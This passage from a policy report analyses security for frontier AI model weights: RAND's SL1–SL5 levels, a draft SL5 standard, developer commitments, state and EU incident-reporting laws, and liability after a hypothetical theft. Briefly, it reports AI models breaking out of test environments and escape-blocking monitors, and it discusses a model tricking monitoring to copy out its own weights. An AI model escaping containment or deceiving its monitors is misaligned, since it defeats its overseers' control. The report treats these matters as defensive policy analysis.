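| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews | Insiders, and criminal groups that target the company |
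| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, a programme to detect disloyal staff | State agencies |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | A state that makes the theft a top priority |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | Perhaps the same states, on a good day |

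### How the levels work

A company meets much of SL1 by using modern computers and a reputable cloud provider. SL2 is mostly well-known good practice, such as prompt software updates and strong passwords, applied without gaps. Its most important step for protecting weights is to keep them in a few monitored places, because a developer can't guard a copy it has lost track of. RAND left insider threats out of SL2, though it called them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

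SL3 changes how the developer's staff work. Most researchers can use a model without reading the file that contains it, so they work through a restricted interface that passes on requests and results but makes the weights hard to copy. The most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. RAND also assumes that some defences will fail, because the attacker may be an employee or know of a software flaw that nobody else has found. It therefore calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

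At SL4, the developer builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One is a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. For example, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take under six hours at 100 megabytes a second but 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives the developer far longer to notice the theft. Another protection is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

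At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for those in use for customers, and even approved staff cannot take large amounts of data out of the room. RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve this. It also defined SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels, saying that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop its class of attacker, while one at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" do so.

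The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would stop attackers whose methods are mostly secret.

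### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make the top level, SL5, something a developer could build. It wants US developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was published as a preliminary draft in March 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which says they don't necessarily endorse it.

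The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To keep such an attacker out, the developer would do its research on a network with no connection to the outside world and hold the weights there in still more isolated "weight enclaves", which run only tested and digitally signed code. It would move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks or similar media. The rooms would normally have no windows and would be shielded against radio leakage, and at least two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times.

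This first version covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised hardware. By June it had 43 controls, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* website. The standard leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between sites against a state. No one can yet reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model. Current AI chips also aren't secure enough, partly because their makers don't try to protect them against physical attack, and new security features take years to develop.

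In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to measure how much productivity it would lose, but had put little work into physical security to match. It planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future", but did not claim to have reached SL5.

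Developers may reach SL5 too late to protect the models that need it most. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields including weapons development and AI itself. That is at least a year before the Task Force's target for SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that, on the present course, AI will be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

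### What the higher levels cost

The strictest measures slow research down. At SL5, researchers could not run new code on the weights until it had passed testing and signing. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their limits on data transfer might also rule out training one model across several distant sites. They suggest carrying updates between sites on physical media once a day, but call the idea speculative.

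Serving customers is even harder to combine with SL5, because a model that answers the public needs some connection to the outside world. Limits on outgoing data help less as a service grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a busy service sends out 3 megabytes of text a second. Its limit can't be lower than that, and a thief who somehow used the whole allowance could remove 2 terabytes in about eight days. (The customers would get no answers in the meantime, so somebody would probably notice.)

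If a developer keeps one copy of a model on a sealed network for research and sells access to another on connected servers, a thief would target the less protected copy. SL5 is therefore much more useful for a model that the developer uses only internally than for one it also sells access to. The draft standard gives automated AI research as a primary use.

Security work also takes people away from products. In April 2026, before that summer's incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. A competitor that made no such effort could have spent those months on its products.

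### How secure developers are now

No developer publishes enough detail for an outsider to score it confidently on RAND's scale. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk published on 30 May 2025, that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, and that some were much further behind. This is one person's estimate, and it predates the hardening work of 2026. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, so she knows many of the companies' security staff but also has a reason to stress the shortfall.

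Anthropic's account from the same month is broadly consistent with hers. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard with Claude Opus 4 and described it as more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls included a requirement that two people approve access to weights, and early limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems.

RAND's SL3 covers disloyal employees, while Anthropic's similarly named standard left protection against "more sophisticated insider threats" as work still to do. State attackers were also outside the standard's main scope. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's standard and still lose its weights to an intelligence agency or a well-placed engineer, two of the thieves that worry security experts most.

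Evidence since then is patchy. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued in April that a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos model showed the company's security was inadequate to guard dangerous capabilities. According to thezvi's *AI #192*, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, in October through flaws in other companies' products. Neither report says that anyone took weights. These cases show weaknesses around the model, but they are not enough to determine a security level.

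### What developers have promised

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* lists a safety roadmap and regular risk reports among the main additions. The earlier policy required a higher standard of protection for any model that crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic can change the roadmap's goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them simply because it fails to meet them. It has already moved the deadline for the first phase of its isolated-network project from May to September 2026 to free people for more general security work.

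Anthropic's main security goal now has a target date of 1 July 2027. By then, the company aims to make a "strong majority" of the improvements on an internal list. It sensibly withholds details that might help attackers, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the goal is. Anthropic's employees and board can read the full version.

Anthropic also says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It promises in its roadmap to apply protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses if a model could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, to cause a chemical or biological catastrophe far worse than Covid-19. That promise does not commit the company to stopping a state from stealing the weights, although states are among the actors most able to use such a model.

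According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised less by 2025. DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially increase a person's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not stop a well-funded terrorist group, one of the attackers most likely to want such a model. Nevo found no commitment by OpenAI to specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This is a critic's reading, since Nevo co-wrote RAND's 2024 study and was arguing for a large government programme. But outsiders would struggle to check a promise without a stated attacker or security level.

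### What changed after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Protection against weight theft depends on keeping a system sealed and noticing when it is not, and these incidents tested both, though none was a theft of weights.

Anthropic said that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. In August, Anthropic replied to the wider concern by saying that its internal security had not contributed, because the incidents happened in an outside company's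 environment where someone had left internet access open. That is a fair defence of how it stores model weights, but not of its monitoring, which for most tests checked only a sample of records afterwards.

Anthropic made most of its improvements to weight security before the disclosures, as part of the effort that began in April. It cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems containing weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. After July it concentrated on containing its own models. It paused some tests and higher-risk training, moved dangerous tests to stronger isolation, and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asked outside testers to follow similar rules. In October it added security goals for physical data centres and for the computing platforms it runs itself.

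OpenAI was also trying to secure the environment where it trains its frontier models, according to thezvi. He reported in late October that METR had tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and judged that there was more work to do.

### Whether a company can hold off a state

One reason to think no company can do this alone is that a leading state can spend years on one target, use flaws nobody else has discovered, and place or pressure people inside the company. A private developer can check references and monitor its staff, but it lacks a government's powers and secret intelligence. RAND concluded that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national-security community, and Thiergart regards SL5 as the first level the industry and government must build together.

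Nevo also argues that developers have too little reason to invest in better security. Each would pay the full cost but suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and one that invests far more than its rivals may fall behind them. Competition therefore discourages each company from buying protection that all of them might accept if their rivals had to buy it too.

Partial security is still worthwhile, because most attackers are not top-priority state operations. According to RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a developer could introduce 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders step by step within six to twelve months. If gangs are more likely than states to let a stolen copy reach terrorists, as in the earlier worked example, stopping the gangs would remove most of the added weapons risk.

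SL4 would help against states too. RAND estimated that leading agencies can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but reserve their greatest efforts for a handful of targets. A state would have to use one of those few efforts on a developer at SL4. This argument is weakened by the fact that AI is making attackers more capable. In *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety expects AI capabilities to improve much faster than computer security. The group used this to argue for slower AI development, but it is also a reason to treat SL3 as a minimum that will need regular strengthening.

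Proposals for government help differ mainly in how much the state would do itself:

- *Standards.* *AI Integrity* (2026) wants NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write voluntary standards for frontier developers, eventually covering routine state attacks.
- *Incentives.* Thiergart suggests cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given level.
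- *Testing and intelligence.* Nevo wants US agencies to attack important AI systems every three months as an exercise, share warnings about foreign operations, and help companies vet staff.
- *Secure facilities.* Nevo also proposes government-owned data centres, beginning with small prototypes that could take in a model if its developer discovered after training that it was dangerous. The full-sized centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

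The government would need to adapt its usual methods. Thiergart says that US security clearances take too long for the industry, that many key technical staff are not US citizens, and that the strict division of information common in secret programmes would slow research too much. Government involvement would not guarantee success either. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies.

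Voluntary standards are the cheapest of these proposals and would give developers and their critics a common way to describe progress. On their own, they would do little about the competitive pressure Nevo describes, since a company could still save money by ignoring them. Regular attacks by government testers would probably be the most useful early step, because they would replace the companies' claims and outsiders' guesses with evidence and could start before an SL5 data centre is built.

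## What the law requires developers to secure and report

Some of developers' security promises now have legal force. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks and report certain incidents. But none of these laws sets a security level like RAND's, and the three state laws require developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to a death or injury.

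The state laws are closely related. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's archive of AI laws reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In June of that year, New York had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, but legislators then rewrote it to match California's more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

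| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations |
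| Security duty | Publish and follow its own practices for protecting unreleased weights | Same, described in detail | Same, with an outside audit | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| When a theft is reportable | If it results in death or bodily injury | Same as California | Same as California | If it leads to serious harm; under a voluntary code, without waiting for harm |
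| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; five days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
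| Can victims sue under it? | No | No | No | No |

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording.

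The word "storage" matters because a developer that keeps dangerous weights on a poorly guarded server creates a risk of theft even if it never offers the model to customers. Its risk assessments should therefore cover theft.

The definition leaves out information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's chatbot or a free open-weight model. This is stricter than the but-for test in a civil claim, where the availability of other models could defeat the victims' case. What counts as similar is still open to argument. If the facts are scattered across 50 scientific papers, a model that assembles them into one plan arguably gives the user something the papers don't.

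The single-incident rule could exclude a series of smaller attacks. For example, five chemical attacks that each injured 20 people would injure 100 in all, but none would reach the threshold if a court treated them as separate incidents.

### Who has to comply

All three state laws apply to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

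Smaller developers of frontier models must still report incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore hide a fatal incident without being fined under these laws.

The computing threshold also excludes some dangerous models. A company that distils a frontier model may need far less computing power than the original developer did, so its copy can fall outside the laws however capable it is. The laws also don't cover hosting companies unless they train frontier models themselves. If criminals stole weights from a host such as Fireworks, any duty to report would fall on the model's developer, which might not know about the breach.

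### What developers must secure

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects. One is its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little firmer and requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

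None of the laws defines "unreleased". The word could cover only the weights of models that the developer hasn't launched, or any weights that it hasn't published. The second reading is more natural, because the word describes the weights, and customers who use a model through an account never receive them. The first reading would leave out the weights of the most widely used closed models, which would make little sense in a law about catastrophic risk.

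The developer decides how strong its protection should be. A company that promised SL2 and achieved it would comply fully, although SL2 doesn't stop criminal gangs that target the company. If it promised SL4 but reached only SL3, it would be breaking the law despite being better protected. This may discourage ambitious promises. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The duty is still useful, because a court can penalise a large developer for neglecting precautions it claimed to be taking.

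Outsiders may learn little from the published framework, since all three laws allow developers to redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses this problem best. From 2028, it requires each large developer to hire an auditor, who can read the unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

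However, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law, which in practice largely means following its own framework. An audit could confirm that a company follows its security plan without judging whether the plan is good enough. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to build expertise. But the framework requirement in Illinois also starts only in 2028, so during 2027 the state will require incident reports but no published plan for protecting weights.

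### Routine reports

Developers must also report on their models even if no incident has occurred. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outsiders were involved in them. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

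Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. They could give officials early notice of a powerful model that the public hasn't seen. Such a model would also be an attractive target for thieves, but the summaries don't have to list attempted thefts, and the duty covers only assessments the developer has made.

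### When a theft becomes reportable

All three state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". One kind is unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of, a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". On the most natural reading, the injury condition applies to all three acts, so a thief could copy all of a developer's model weights without creating a reportable incident if no one is killed or injured. California's Act directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, but a judge could hardly ignore the condition.

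New York's original bill would have made developers report a much wider range of events, including more thefts, than the final law does. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it covered the compromise or release of weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90% from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster. The state kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so developers must report faster there than in California.

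The injury condition defeats much of the purpose of reporting. The California and New York legislatures both said they required reports partly to get prompt warning of emerging risks. A warning about a theft is most useful before an attack, when the police could look for the stolen copy and DNA suppliers could check their orders more carefully. Even after an attack, the developer may not realise that it has to report the theft, because it can't monitor how the copy is used.

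One argument for the condition is that minor intrusions are common, and a duty to report every one could make serious cases harder to spot. Another is that a leaked report might reveal a weakness to other attackers, although all three states exempt the reports from public-records laws. These are good reasons to exclude trivial incidents, but not the confirmed copying of a frontier model's weights.

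The states don't require an injury in every case. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If nobody was hurt, a developer would probably have to report a model that tricked the monitoring system and copied out its own weights, but would not have to report a spy who copied the same weights.

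Distillation and misuse through an ordinary account don't count as theft of weights, because the user never gets access to the weights. Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, so such misuse can become reportable, but only after the harm has happened. Anthropic's five biology cases don't appear to have been reportable under these laws, since there is no public evidence that the work harmed anyone.

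### Penalties and private lawsuits

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties described above. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so fines alone give large developers little reason to spend more on security. An investigation or bad publicity might worry them more.

New York and Illinois expressly refuse to create a right for victims to sue under their Acts, and California's Act doesn't give them one either. But all three preserve people's rights under other laws. Victims can still sue for negligence, and may be able to use a breach of these statutes as evidence. (A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers from much of that liability, as Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported.)

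### The European rules

The EU's AI Act imposes a more general security duty. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful general-purpose models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that keeps its own security promises may still fall short of this duty, because the European Commission can decide that the protection was inadequate. The possible fines are also much larger than the American ones. For example, a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

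Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines these by their results, which include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. On that wording alone, a theft that has caused no such harm is probably not a serious incident.

A code of practice published in July 2025 largely fills this gap for the companies that sign it. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. They also set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers without state backing, and any others the company should expect. The code doesn't list states, but a leading developer would struggle to argue that it shouldn't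 expect attacks from them.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these commitments. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but can show this in other ways.

The code exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is already free to download. The exemption makes sense when the free model is better at everything, because a thief would gain little. But a model that is weaker overall than the free one could still be better at biology, so overall capability would be a poor guide to whether its weights need protection.

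### Federal rules and the fight over pre-emption

No US federal statute appears to set security standards for a private developer's model weights or specifically require the developer to report their theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

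Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had issued an export rule that would have required developers to get a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

The export rule would have done little to prevent theft, because thieves don't apply for licences. It would have been more useful for controlling lawful transfers, such as a developer moving its weights to a foreign data centre with weak security. It didn't apply to published weights.

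In 2025, members of the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which proposed that the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI from foreign theft. Developers would not have had to follow the guide.

In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP. The accord is voluntary, so companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

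Congress could also override, or pre-empt, the state laws. The Trump administration wants one federal law in place of differing state rules, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes how New York's governor signed the RAISE Act during this dispute. But an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress doesn't appear to have overridden these statutes as of early October 2026.

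California and New York can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, although New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois can do the same only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits.

### What Anthropic asks of governments

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposed rules written mainly for the US federal government. Any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights would be a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 15 days of discovering the theft or having good reason to believe one had happened. Access that involved neither copying nor malicious changes would not count, which would exclude many trivial cases.

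Developers would also have to maintain a security programme that protects against insiders as well as outsiders and is proportionate to the harm a theft could cause. They would carry out regular test attacks and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and their progress in fixing them. Outside evaluators with access to models without safeguards would need suitable protection too. The government would create channels for developers to report distillation to the agency and to each other.

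These proposals address theft clearly better than the state laws do. But they set no minimum security level, so a developer and the agency could disagree about how much protection is enough. The four risks Anthropic puts first include biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The 15-day reporting deadline is also slow, since a thief could post the weights online within hours.

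The company stands to benefit from some of these proposals, since reporting channels would help its campaign against distillation. Others could cost it money, including penalties that grow with worldwide revenue and a provision that following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. The company also asks Congress not to override state laws unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strictest proposals.

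### A theft that has hurt nobody yet

Suppose a thief copies a large American developer's weights on 1 February 2027 and the developer finds out on 1 March. It doesn't know who has the copy, and nobody has been hurt.

None of the three state laws requires a report of this theft, because it isn't yet a critical safety incident. The month's delay makes no difference, since the deadlines run from when the developer discovers such an incident or has reason to believe that one has occurred. The states also have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but it applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so read literally, it would not apply even if the thief announced a plan to kill people.

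If the developer offers the model in the EU and has signed the code, it should tell the AI Office by 6 March. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that the Act requires no report until serious harm occurs. The duty to report is less clear if the thief took an unreleased model, because the Act is written mainly for models on the European market.

A developer whose shares trade on an American stock exchange may have to disclose a cybersecurity incident to its investors. Federal securities rules give it four business days to do so once it decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. The US attorney general can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety. The rule exists to protect investors, and a privately held developer may have no such duty.

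Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer would have to tell the federal agency by 16 March. Under current law, it could tell the FBI voluntarily, and would have good reason to if it wanted help finding the copy.

State law allows the developer to stay silent about the theft, but all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer would therefore break the law by knowingly assuring the public that no one had taken its weights. If the theft succeeded because the developer ignored its own framework, California and New York could penalise that failure separately, though neither requires the developer to report it.

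An employee might report the theft instead. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing these risks if they reasonably believe the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report their concern to the state attorney general or a federal authority. A security engineer who thought the stolen copy created such a danger would probably qualify. New York's Act has no equivalent protection.

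If an attack in June injures one person and investigators trace it to the stolen copy, the theft becomes reportable, because a single injury is enough for this kind of incident. Once the developer learns of the connection, it has 72 hours to report to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report to California, but the authorities may already have lost three months they could have spent searching for the copy.

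## The liability of the thief, the weapon maker and foreign states

Suppose an American developer secures its best model to SL2, which leaves it vulnerable to insiders and to criminal gangs that target it. A gang bribes an engineer, copies the weights and sells them to a broker abroad. The broker sells them to a small group, which removes the model's refusals, questions it for months and releases a pathogen that kills many people.

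The losses come to $30 billion if doctors contain the outbreak and $10 trillion if the disease spreads around the world. Both figures are invented for illustration, but neither is absurd. The smaller equals 6,000 deaths at $5 million each, and the larger is below the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States alone.

### The crime of taking the weights

US federal law protects weights as trade secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret. Limiting access and telling staff that the information is confidential would ordinarily count as reasonable measures. A developer at SL2 does much more than that, so its weights should qualify. Published weights don't qualify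 because they are no longer secret. Passing this test is little evidence that the developer protected the public well enough, because the test only decides whether the information was a trade secret.

Prosecutors can choose between two main offences. Theft of trade secrets requires proof that the thief meant somebody other than the owner to benefit and knew that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Both offences also cover anyone who buys or possesses a secret knowing that it is stolen, so they could reach the broker and the group as well as the gang. They also apply to foreigners if part of the crime takes place in the United States, as it would if the gang copied the weights from American servers.

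A guilty organisation can face a much larger fine than an individual. *Economic espionage* (2021), a section of the U.S. Code, allows a fine of up to three times the secret's value to the organisation, including the research costs it avoided. If a foreign company stole weights that would have cost it $500 million to develop, the maximum fine would be at least $1.5 billion. None of that money would go to the victims of a later attack.

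### Two insiders who stole secrets

American prosecutors don't appear to have brought a case over stolen frontier weights. The best-known AI theft case is against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged in 2024. He took confidential material on the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models, but not model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

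In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions and let the others stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the order, which concerns the period from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme until later in 2023.

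On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a serious theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. NDTV Profit reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. By late October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

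Peter Williams's case is closer to the hypothetical, because he stole dangerous software and sold it to a broker. Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a US defence contractor that makes hacking tools for the American government and its allies. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He had sold eight components to a Russian firm that advertises the Russian government as a customer. The security news site Zero Day reports that he kept stealing while he led Trenchant's investigation into the leak.

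Prosecutors wanted Williams to pay $35 million in restitution, but the judge ordered him to pay $10 million to his former employer and its parent company. In a theft case, the victim is normally the owner of the secret. In the hypothetical, that would be the developer, so any restitution for the theft would go to it rather than to the families of the dead.

### The crimes of making the weapon and helping to make it

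Other federal offences cover the attack itself and the help that made it possible.

| Offence | Whom it fits in the hypothetical | State of mind required | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The group, and anyone who knowingly helped it | Knowingly having an agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly assisting | Life |
| Chemical weapons | The same people, if the weapon were chemical | Knowingly making, using or helping with the weapon | Life, or the death penalty, if someone dies |
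| Material support for a listed crime | A broker who knew the plan | Knowing or intending that the support would be used for the crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| Material support for a designated terrorist organisation | A broker who knew who the buyer was | Knowing that the organisation was designated or engaged in terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

None of these laws treats a general-purpose model as a weapon. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) defines a chemical weapon as toxic chemicals, munitions that release them, or equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. But it also forbids helping someone "in any way" to make or use one, which could include supplying a model. The Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) similarly punishes anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation acquire a biological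 weapon.

The material-support offences fit the sale of weights best, because they define support as any property, "tangible or intangible", or service. The crimes listed in the U.S. Code's *Providing material support to terrorists* include offences involving biological and chemical weapons, nuclear material and weapons of mass destruction. A broker who sold a model to a group he knew was planning such an attack would be guilty even if he never discussed biology with it. If the group was a designated terrorist organisation, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that he knew about the attack. He couldn't safely avoid asking questions either, because American courts can treat deliberate blindness to the facts as knowledge.

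The gang might escape responsibility for the deaths if it believed it was selling to an ordinary competitor of the developer. A merely careless developer would not be guilty of any of these offences, because they all require knowledge or intent.

### Why victims would collect almost nothing

The victims could sue the attackers for causing the deaths. If the attack counted as international terrorism, American victims could claim three times their losses under a federal statute. But if those losses were $30 billion, the judgment would be $90 billion, which none of the attackers could pay.

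The attackers may have died of the disease they released. The broker may live in a country that won't extradite him or enforce an American judgment, and investigators may never identify the gang. *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, says that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or those who benefit are overseas. Liability insurance wouldn't help much either, since it generally excludes harm the policyholder caused on purpose.

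Even a rich thief could pay only a tiny part of the loss. If the gang paid the victims as much as the judge ordered Williams to pay his former employers, the money would cover one three-thousandth of the smaller loss and one-millionth of the larger.

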